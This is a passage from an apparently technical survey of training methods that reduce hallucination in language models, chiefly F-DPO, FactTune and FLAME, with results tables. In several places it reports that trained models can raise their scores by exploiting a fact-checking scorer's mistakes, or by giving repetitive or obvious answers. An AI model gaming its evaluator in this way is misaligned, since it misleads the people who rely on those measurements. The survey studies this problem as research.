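| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
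| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven, but left Gemma-2-2B's rate slightly higher than before training. All the rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit a test of 500 prompts. At that size, Gemma-2-2B gave nine more hallucinated answers after F-DPO and Gemma-2-9B gave two fewer, so either change could be due to chance. The improvements in the three Qwen models and the two Llama models are too large to be due to chance.

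Chaduvula and colleagues tested the swap and the margin separately on five models. On Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone reduced it to 15.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone gave a rate of 6.4%, slightly better than using both.

The margin may work without the swap because it gives misordered pairs almost no weight. If $\Delta h$ is −1 and the pair keeps its original order, its starting weight is $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005. The comparison therefore mainly shows the gain from reversing misordered pairs after their harmful effect has been removed. On Qwen3-8B, reversing them lowered the rate from 15.0% to 8.4%.

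Removing the pairs in which both answers were false raised the rate on three of the five models tested, including from 0.8% to 2.4% on Qwen2.5-14B, and lowered it on the other two. Such pairs can still teach a model to write clearly or stay on topic, even though they also train it towards a false answer.

### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels for training and also graded the results, so the same errors could affect both. Suppose it consistently labels a wrong date for a treaty as correct, and a rater has correctly preferred the answer with the right date. GPT-4o-mini labels the right date a hallucination, so F-DPO reverses the correctly ordered pair and gives it extra weight. In the test, GPT-4o-mini gives the wrong date a high score, so the trained model's measured hallucination rate falls even though the model has become less accurate.

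GPT-4o-mini had different instructions for labelling and grading. The labelling prompt was very strict and counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinations. A true but incomplete answer could therefore get the same label as a false one, and the pair would stay in the wrong order. The grading prompt told GPT-4o-mini not to be a harsh critic. These different instructions make the two sets of judgements less alike, but they don't correct facts that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong under either prompt.

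Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human annotations on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. This is good evidence that the scores are broadly sensible, but weaker evidence that they avoid the kind of error described above, because the two sets can agree closely overall and still differ on the claims that GPT-4o-mini consistently misjudges.

The grades also reflected more than factual accuracy. In one published example, the prompt was a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factuality, with a rationale that cited illegality and ethics. The F-DPO model largely refused and scored 9. If F-DPO makes refusals more common, the measured hallucination rate can fall even if the model's factual claims are no more accurate.

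TruthfulQA provides a check that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini, because the benchmark has its own answer key. Chaduvula and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | Accuracy, one correct option (MC1) | Score, several correct options (MC2) | Similarity of written answers to true reference answers (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 35.7% | 0.315 |
| SFT on factual answers | 39.3% | 29.6% | 0.383 |
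| Standard DPO | 47.2% | 36.2% | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 58.5% | 53.1% | 0.306 |

F-DPO improved both multiple-choice results, while training on factual answers by imitation made them worse. This supports the view that negative examples teach something that correct answers alone do not. However, the written answers resembled the reference answers slightly less than before training. ROUGE-L measures this resemblance by overlapping wording, so a short correct answer can score badly. The multiple-choice gains may partly reflect the wording of the options, since, as discussed earlier, a classifier can do well on a version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

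A second test used the 805 general prompts of AlpacaEval, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Four of the seven models had a lower hallucination rate after F-DPO than before it. Qwen3-8B had improved the most in the main test, but here its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%. The other six models' helpfulness scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

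Before training, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 42.4% on the main test but only 1.7% on AlpacaEval. Its helpfulness score was also much lower on the main test, 4.76 compared with 8.21. Something other than false claims may have made many of its main-test answers worse, and fixing that may account for part of the fivefold reduction.

### Better labels

GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers from the question and answer alone. Findeis and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky for long answers. With a simple prompt, the larger GPT-4o identified the more accurate answer in only 63% of their pairs, about the same share as the human annotators if ties count as misses. Accuracy rose to 81% when a program split the answers into claims and checked them by web search. Search helped much less with a more detailed prompt that asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first. With that prompt,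 accuracy was 78% without search and 80% with it.

Jain and colleagues combined automated and human labels. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. The rater was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Using human verdicts for them and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

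The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the AI rater's findings on the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI rater's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best, raising people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI rater was right without lowering it where the AI rater was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from people who had this evidence.

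Practice may explain some of the last gain, because many of the same people could take part in several rounds. In a later round, people rating without help were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without showing them any evidence. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

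Another form of help is a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, but studies conflict on whether it helps. In Jain and colleagues' study, a single round of opposing arguments did not improve on unassisted judgement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage from the forms of assistance they tested, even when participants could search the internet.

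The evidence is also mixed on whether debate can improve automated labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when a weaker model supplies the reward labels for a stronger one, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that only the human judges improved.

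## FactTune: preference pairs made by automated fact-checking

Human raters sometimes choose the false answer, and checking answers carefully by hand is expensive, so Tian and colleagues built preference pairs without human labels. Their method, FactTune, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024, and several later experiments rerun it as a baseline.

### From a prompt to preference pairs

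Each prompt is either a request for a short biography of a well-known person or a medical question, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. A language model writes several answers to each prompt. A program splits every answer into claims, scores the claims and averages the scores. It then compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, marks the one with the higher average as chosen and the other as rejected, and discards ties.

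With $m$ prompts and $n$ answers to each, this gives up to $m\binom{n}{2}$ pairs. The biography data covered 288 people with ten answers each, which makes at most 12,960 pairs. The medical data covered 150 conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question, which makes at most 13,500. Most answers are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. For example, the fifth-best of ten biographies is chosen in five pairs and rejected in four.

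Before DPO, the model goes through SFT on all the sampled answers, good and bad. Tian and colleagues used this SFT model as their main baseline. It has learned from the same answers as the final model but not from their ranking, so comparing the two shows what the ranking adds. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the rejected answers would require another copy of the model, trained only to imitate the highest-scoring answers.

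### Two ways to score a claim

One version of FactTune scores each answer by its FActScore. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small fine-tuned model checks them against the subject's Wikipedia article.

The other version uses the model's own confidence, measured from 20 replies to a question that GPT-3.5 writes about each claim. If $p_i$ is the share of replies in the $i$-th group of matching replies, the claim gets one of two scores:

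$$\text{maximum confidence} = \max_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For a calibrated model, expected confidence is the chance that a random reply is correct. Suppose such a model gives 1955 as the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth year in 70% of its replies and 1953 in the rest. Its expected confidence is then $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

FactTune prompts GPT-3.5 to write a specific question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A vaguer question, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", could draw the reply "basketball", which would lower the score even if the model knew his instrument.

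In their preprint, Tian and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a biography of Ma that contains several mistakes. The table shows four claims from that biography, with invented replies added.

| Claim in the biography | True? | Replies to the question | Maximum confidence | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1951 | No | 1955 (14), 1953 (6) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Born in Paris | Yes | Paris (20) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
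| Is a flutist | No | Cello (19), violin (1) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Began his career at ten | No | Four (8), five (6), seven (4), ten (2) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 1 of 4 | | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The claim that Ma is a flutist scores 0.95 even though none of the replies agrees with it, because both formulas measure how consistently the model answers the question without comparing the replies with the claim. A biography with all four facts right would therefore get the same scores, apart from random variation in the replies. Under the Wikipedia method, the score would rise from 25% to 100%.

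Leaving out the start of Ma's career would raise the biography's maximum-confidence score from 0.76 to 0.88, even if it still called him a flutist. Confidence-scored pairs can teach a model to avoid subjects where its confidence is low, but they give little direct help in choosing between "cellist" and "flutist", while Wikipedia-scored pairs can help with both.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on 125 new people and 100 new medical conditions. They counted claims with FActScore, so "correct" here means that Wikipedia supports the claim. The published results for Llama-2-7B, as averages per answer, were:

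| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy | Medicine: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Wikipedia-scored pairs | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Maximum-confidence pairs | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Expected-confidence pairs | 12.7 | 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 | 5.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat, for comparison | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |

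Training on preference pairs scored against Wikipedia reduced errors by 57% in biographies and 52% in medical answers. The biographies grew from about 20 claims to 22 and the medical answers stayed at 16 to 17, so shorter answers cannot explain the drop.

Confidence-scored pairs removed fewer errors and reduced the number of correct claims in biographies. Correct claims fell further on the older Llama-1-7B, where maximum-confidence pairs reduced them from 13.5 to 9.7 per biography and errors from 6.5 to 2.4. Accuracy was 81.9%, slightly better than the 81.2% from Wikipedia-scored pairs, but the Wikipedia-scored model gave 14.5 correct claims per biography. In medicine, however, confidence-scored pairs increased the number of correct claims on both models.

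The Wikipedia-scored model wrote less fluently than the SFT model. When GPT-4 compared 100 of its answers with the SFT model's, it judged the Wikipedia-scored model's answers more fluent only 33% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on maximum-confidence pairs and 80% for the one trained on expected-confidence pairs. *FLAME* (2024) also reports that this kind of training makes models worse at following instructions, which the next section examines.

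### Starting from a chat model

Llama-2-Chat had already gone through RLHF, and FactTune improved it much less:

| Further training of Llama-2-Chat | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy | Medicine: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Wikipedia-scored pairs | 20.0 | 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 | 6.2 | 66.7% |
| Maximum-confidence pairs | 19.1 | 5.0 | 79.5% | 12.6 | 7.2 | 62.7% |
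| Expected-confidence pairs | 18.8 | 5.1 | 78.4% | 11.5 | 6.4 | 63.9% |
| Wikipedia-scored pairs from the other subject | 21.1 | 5.5 | 79.6% | 11.6 | 6.7 | 63.5% |

Training on pairs scored against Wikipedia removed 30% of the errors in biographies but only 7% of those in medical answers. Training on pairs scored by model confidence removed about two correct claims from biographies for each error it removed. In medicine, training on maximum-confidence pairs increased errors from 6.7 to 7.2 per answer but also added three correct claims per answer.

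The chat model's biographies were more accurate to begin with, which left less to correct. But its medical answers started out no better than the SFT model's, and their accuracy rose by only 5 points, compared with 18 for the SFT model. The source of the training answers may also help explain the smaller gains. Tian and colleagues say they sampled answers from the model being trained, but when describing the data they name Llama-1-7B as the source. If Llama-2-Chat was also trained on those answers, its negative examples were not on-policy and may have contained few of its own mistakes. The 20 replies in every experiment also came from Llama-1-7B, so the confidence scores for the Llama-2 models came from an older model.

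### The headline figures

The abstracts of both versions compare FactTune with Llama-2-Chat. The preprint reports 58% fewer errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers, which matches its table. Tian and colleagues used larger test sets for the published version, and its abstract reports reductions of 53% for biographies and 50% for medical answers.

The published table matches the abstract's second figure but not its first. The share of incorrect claims in biographies is 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat and 12.0% for FactTune, a reduction of 47%. FactTune's error rate is 53% of the chat model's, so the abstract may give the share of errors that remained instead of the share removed.

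These comparisons are also between two different models, because their FactTune model started from the original Llama-2-7B, not Llama-2-Chat. Applying FactTune to Llama-2-Chat reduced its error rate by 21% in biographies and 13% in medicine.

The baseline can also change the result. In the preprint, the Llama-1 SFT model made 12.2 errors per biography, compared with 6.5 in the published version. FactTune made about 3.7 errors in both versions, so the apparent reduction fell from 69% to 43%.

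### Transfer to other subjects

Tian and colleagues also trained the chat model on one subject and tested it on the other (last row of the chat-model table). Training on medicine raised accuracy on biographies by 2.2 points, about half the gain from training on biographies. Training on biographies raised medical accuracy by 1.6 points, but only because the answers contained more correct claims, while the number of errors hardly changed.

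Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested transfer more widely. They trained two chat models, each on about 2,700 pairs of biographies scored against Wikipedia, then tested them on biographies and three other tasks. One task used questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize).

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before → after DPO |
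|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Long answers on other topics (FActScore) | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Questions with a false premise (accuracy) | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |
| Short factual questions (accuracy) | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |

The gains on biographies are close to those Tian and colleagues reported, although this test had only 44 prompts. Long answers on other topics improved less, and short answers got worse.

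Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training changed the models too little outside biographies. They compared which tokens the Llama-2 model favoured before and after training, and found less than a third as many changes in long answers on other topics as in biographies. That fits the small gains on those answers, but not the 27-point fall in Llama-3's accuracy on false premises. Prompts for biographies of real people contain no false premises, so the pairs gave the model no practice at rejecting them. But the Llama-2 model improved on the same questions, so the effect depends on the model.

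Adding about 2,000 pairs on single facts that Llama-3 judged correctly only some of the time raised its accuracy on false premises to 67.3%, still well below its original level. Its accuracy on short questions rose to 77.3%, above its original level.

A wider range of topics may improve transfer. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,682 questions with a variant of DPO that a later section describes. Accuracy on unseen topics reached 69.0% when every question was about a different topic, and 65.0% when the questions covered only 894 topics.

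### Testing with the training scorer

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the negative examples and to measure the results. A model could therefore improve its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. As a check, they hired people to count the errors in 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models:

| Subject | Judge | SFT | Wikipedia-scored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
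| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medicine | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medicine | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

Human raters found a large improvement in both subjects, though FActScore overstated the medical gain by about ten points. The raters used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so the test shows whether FActScore checked answers against those articles correctly, but not whether the articles were complete.

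Gu and colleagues reran FactTune on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it with a different scorer, ANAH-v2, which marks each sentence as correct or hallucinated. On 177 questions, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 56.8%. But the answers also became longer, and they contained slightly more incorrect sentences (499, up from 476) along with many more correct ones.

When Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 instead of FActScore to choose the pairs, ordinary DPO raised the share to 68.4% and cut the incorrect sentences to 206. They conclude that the choice of training scorer strongly affects the result. But ANAH-v2 also scored this test. Under FActScore, the two versions were almost level, at 23.4% with ANAH-v2 pairs and 22.7% with FActScore pairs, so much of the apparent advantage may come from testing the ANAH-v2 version with its own training scorer.

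Answers that contain little information can also score well on FActScore. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite FactTune when they ask whether gains on such measures are real. They showed that models trained to repeat themselves or state the obvious can score over 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. Their method removes claims that another claim implies and gives little weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone, such as that the subject is a person.

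Counts of correct claims do not rule out this problem, because they include obvious claims. A sample biography of Greta Gerwig from the Wikipedia-scored Llama-1 model lists *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* as films she starred in, then lists both again as films she wrote and directed. She co-wrote both, but Noah Baumbach directed them.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors that come from mixing up two people. According to *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), a paragraph that merges a football figure named Dick Hanley with a swimmer of the same name can score 100%, because Wikipedia supports each claim for one or the other. FactTune is less prone to this error because it checks each answer against one given article.

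### Less famous people

Tian and colleagues chose well-known people and common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) tested a version of FactTune in *EVER*, using the 183 people in the original FActScore benchmark, some of them very obscure. (Yao is also an author of FactTune.) Llama-2-7B-Chat's score rose from 36.8% to 45.4%, so more than half of its claims remained unsupported. *EVER* reports only the percentages, which do not show whether the answers became shorter.

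In Gu and colleagues' rerun on 183 biographies from the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 38.0%. Errors per biography fell from 31.6 to 24.0, and correct claims fell from 16.8 to 15.9. The model mostly dropped false claims without adding true ones. One would expect this if the model had never learned most of the facts, since negative examples cannot supply them.

Even these obscure people have Wikipedia pages. For a subject without one, a developer would need another reference text or the confidence-based scorer.

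### Mistakes the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make the consistent mistakes that a confidence-based scorer cannot catch. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer.

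Tian and colleagues tested FactTune only on models with 7 billion parameters, and the reruns by Yuan and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues used models no larger than 8 billion. In a larger model, self-consistent errors would make up a greater share of the mistakes, so the confidence-based scorer would probably miss a greater share too.

Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's replies vary in meaning and is closely related to FactTune's confidence scores. On trivia questions, it ranked an ordinary error from Llama-3.1-8B as more suspect than a correct answer 92% of the time, but it did so for a self-consistent error only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

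A different model can help detect some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by combining signals from inside the model that wrote the answer with signals from a second model, and the largest gain came from a larger model of a different family. They used the method to detect errors, not to choose training pairs. FactTune also used a second model, Llama-1, to score answers for Llama-2, but Llama-1 is an older model from the same family.

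## FLAME: negatives from the model itself and the pull of helpfulness

FactTune's prompts covered two subjects, and its only aim was accuracy. An assistant also has to be useful, and its training answers often come from people or other models. Lin, Gao and colleagues studied both complications in *FLAME*. They first ran a small experiment on who should write the training answers, then designed a full training procedure for an assistant.

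### Accurate answers that made a model worse

In the experiment, the original Llama-2-7B wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people. It then wrote ten more of each person with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For biographies of 183 other people, retrieval raised the model's FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%.

Lin and colleagues trained one copy of the model by SFT on the unaided biographies and another on the retrieval-aided ones. They then ran DPO on each copy with different pairs. For the first copy, they ranked unaided biographies of the same person by FActScore, as in FactTune. For the second, they marked retrieval-aided biographies as chosen and unaided ones as rejected. Only the model in the second row below had access to Wikipedia during the test:

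| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on unaided biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| then DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| then DPO preferring retrieval-aided to unaided | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the model's own pairs removed only 5% of the errors, compared with 57% in FactTune's biographies, probably because many of these 183 people are obscure. Training on the retrieval pairs increased errors by almost half, even though the chosen answers were more accurate on average than the rejected ones.

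### Competing explanations

Lin and colleagues think that the retrieval-aided biographies taught the model to assert facts it had not learned. For example, Wikipedia might supply the year in which a little-known footballer changed clubs. The model has no record of the transfer, so it can learn only to include such a year, not to recall it. When asked about another footballer, it makes up a year. Consistent with this, DPO on the retrieval pairs added about ten claims to each biography without adding any correct ones.

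The two sets of pairs also used different rules for rejecting an answer. The unaided biographies were ranked by FActScore, whereas in the retrieval pairs the retrieval-aided biography was always chosen over the unaided one. Retrieval-aided biographies still contained about 16 errors each, so some of the chosen ones were probably less accurate than their rejected partners. Any stylistic trace of retrieval, such as Wikipedia's phrasing or frequent dates, would also identify the chosen answer in every pair, and the model could learn that style without learning which claims were true. A preference for more claims is a less likely cause, because the retrieval-aided biographies of the test people had slightly fewer claims than the unaided ones. A useful control would pair retrieval-aided biographies with each other and rank them by FActScore, which would keep the unfamiliar facts but remove the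 clue about the source.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) and *P²-DPO* (2026), both on models that describe images, argue that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen answer that the reference model would hardly ever give. Such an answer stays very unlikely even after a large relative rise in its probability, but that rise is enough to shrink the pair's weight in training. This could explain why training failed to help, but not why errors rose by almost half. It also may not apply to the model in the retrieval experiment, which had already gone through SFT on retrieval-aided biographies. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* treats a reference answer as on-policy once SFT has included it.

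The same paper identifies a weakness in pairs that a model writes alone. If both answers contain the same false claim, the pair doesn't teach the model to avoid it. The paper therefore uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to correct the model's answers with as few changes as possible. The model then goes through SFT on the corrected answers before DPO.

A third possibility is that learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on short questions, half of them about facts the model did not know. In their main example, the model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the new ones. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

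Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model slightly towards placing Milan there.

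Interference probably played a smaller part in the retrieval experiment. Interference turns correct answers into incorrect ones, but DPO on the retrieval pairs added eleven errors per biography and removed less than one correct claim. Most of the harm was therefore extra false detail, which fits the explanation in *FLAME* better. Kaplan and colleagues also measured only facts the model had previously known, so their test could not detect invented details about unfamiliar people.

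### The full method

For the full method, Lin and colleagues started from the original Llama-2-70B. Their baseline, which they call standard alignment, begins with SFT on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset, plus 1,630 examples that teach the model to grade answers. The model then writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and grades them itself on a scale of 1 to 5. The highest-graded answer becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair, and the lowest-graded answer becomes the rejected one.

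This baseline uses no human comparisons, but an invented detail can still raise an answer's grade. The grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expert quality, but none specifically for factual accuracy.

FLAME, which stands for factuality-aware alignment, changes the baseline in three ways:

1. The model sorts the prompts by whether they call for factual knowledge. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Of the 3,200 prompts, 1,013 were fact-based.
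2. For the fact-based prompts, SFT uses ten answers from the pre-trained model in place of the human one. To show the model what an answer should look like, the prompt includes five similar questions with their human answers. The other prompts keep their human answers.
3. DPO uses 4,211 factuality pairs as well as 18,603 helpfulness pairs. As in FactTune, a fact-checking program scores the answers against Wikipedia. Each factuality pair sets the highest-scoring answer to a prompt against the lowest-scoring one, unless their helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point.

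The fact-checker was not very reliable. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the Kendall correlation with human annotations was 0.34. This measure is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.34 means the checker and the annotators ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. The final tests used a different fact-checker, but both relied on Wikipedia.

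Sorting the prompts helped keep the model helpful. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from all prompts, the FActScore on biographies rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the model's win rate in helpfulness comparisons fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Keeping the two kinds of pair separate mattered less, since a single score that added helpfulness and factuality gave almost the same FActScore and a win rate of 50.1%.

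### Helpfulness adds detail, and detail adds errors

Helpfulness in the table is the share of comparisons on AlpacaEval in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model to the standard one, so the standard model scores 50% by definition. The last two columns give FActScores on 241 fact-based prompts from AlpacaEval and 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from the FAVA collection.

| Training of Llama-2-70B | Helpfulness | Biographies: FActScore | Correct | Errors | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA |
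|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with five example biographies | – | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| then helpfulness pairs (standard alignment) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| then factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| then both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
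| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| then helpfulness pairs only | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| then both kinds of pair (full FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Training on helpfulness pairs alone made the standard model's biographies 22% longer and raised their average number of errors from 26.8 to 35.0. It added a net 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones, so only 30% of the additions were correct, compared with 44% of the claims before. The added detail seems to have come from what the model knew least reliably. On the AlpacaEval facts, answers grew by 64% and errors also increased, but correct claims increased by a larger proportion, so the FActScore rose by three points. A preference for detail therefore harms accuracy most when the model has little reliable detail to add.

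Full FLAME matched standard alignment in helpfulness and beat it on biographies by 5.6 points. Most of that gain came from changing the SFT data, which alone raised the score from 42.3% to 46.3%. The factuality pairs, which supply the negative examples, added the other 1.6 points. On the other two test sets, the factuality pairs contributed about twice as much as the change in SFT data.

The score of 47.9% on biographies is also lower than the 49.5% that FLAME's model scored after SFT, before training on any negative examples. DPO added six correct claims to each biography, but also nine errors. The pre-trained model scored higher than both, at 53.1%, although it gave the fewest correct claims and had five example biographies in its prompt. On the AlpacaEval facts and FAVA, DPO raised the score by 7.3 and 4.7 points over SFT. Correct claims rose on both sets, while errors fell slightly.

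Factuality pairs can instead favor shorter answers. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the more factual answer in a pair is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, and training on such pairs with DPO can make a model's answers much shorter. In *FLAME*, factuality pairs alone shortened biographies by about 5% but lengthened answers to fact-based AlpacaEval instructions by 23%. *FLAME* discarded pairs with very different helpfulness grades, which may have kept the bias small.

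A few published examples suggest that FLAME's model gave less detail about subjects it had learned less about. The standard model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, while FLAME's model wrote a shorter biography. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

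In standard alignment, the model that grades the answers may know no more than the model that writes them. A reward model trained specifically on factual accuracy can have the same problem. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a general hypothesis about fine-tuning. When a model cannot work out the right output for its unfamiliar training examples, it can still reduce its loss by learning the best single guess for all of them:

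$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as a target answer or a reward. The guess $P$ does not depend on the question, and Kang and colleagues predict that the model will default to it when later given unfamiliar questions.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU with Llama-2-7B. In one training set, the correct option for every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, the trained model favoured the correct option, but as questions became less familiar, its probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The 2025 conference version reports the same kind of fallback for Mistral-7B on trivia questions.

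Kang and colleagues gave an answer 2 points for each correct claim and −3 for each incorrect one, as judged by FActScore. They used these scores to train a standard reward model built on Llama-2-7B. The training answers came from GPT-3.5, which can state many facts that Llama-2-7B cannot, and some answers with true claims unfamiliar to Llama-2-7B received high scores. Since the reward model could not check these claims, it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar material in general, and it greatly overestimated the reward for answers about unfamiliar subjects.

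Scoring a false claim as true does more harm than scoring a true claim as false. Suppose an answer has five correct claims, worth 10 points. Adding a false claim should reduce the score to 7, so training would favour leaving it out. If the reward model scores the claim as true, the total rises to 12 and training favours including it. The opposite mistake deprives the reader of a fact but does not encourage the model to invent one. With accurate scoring, adding a claim that is correct with probability $p$ raises the expected score only if $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, so $p$ must be above 60%.

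To avoid overestimates, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on answers that Llama-2-7B had written itself. Its answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and received low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar material. They then used each reward model to train Llama-2-7B with PPO, starting from the same SFT model. The share of correct claims was:

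| Task | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots of films and books | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The conservative reward model led to about as many correct claims as the standard one and far fewer false ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the answers became vaguer. For example, when asked about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the PPO model described only a series of short films featuring puppets.

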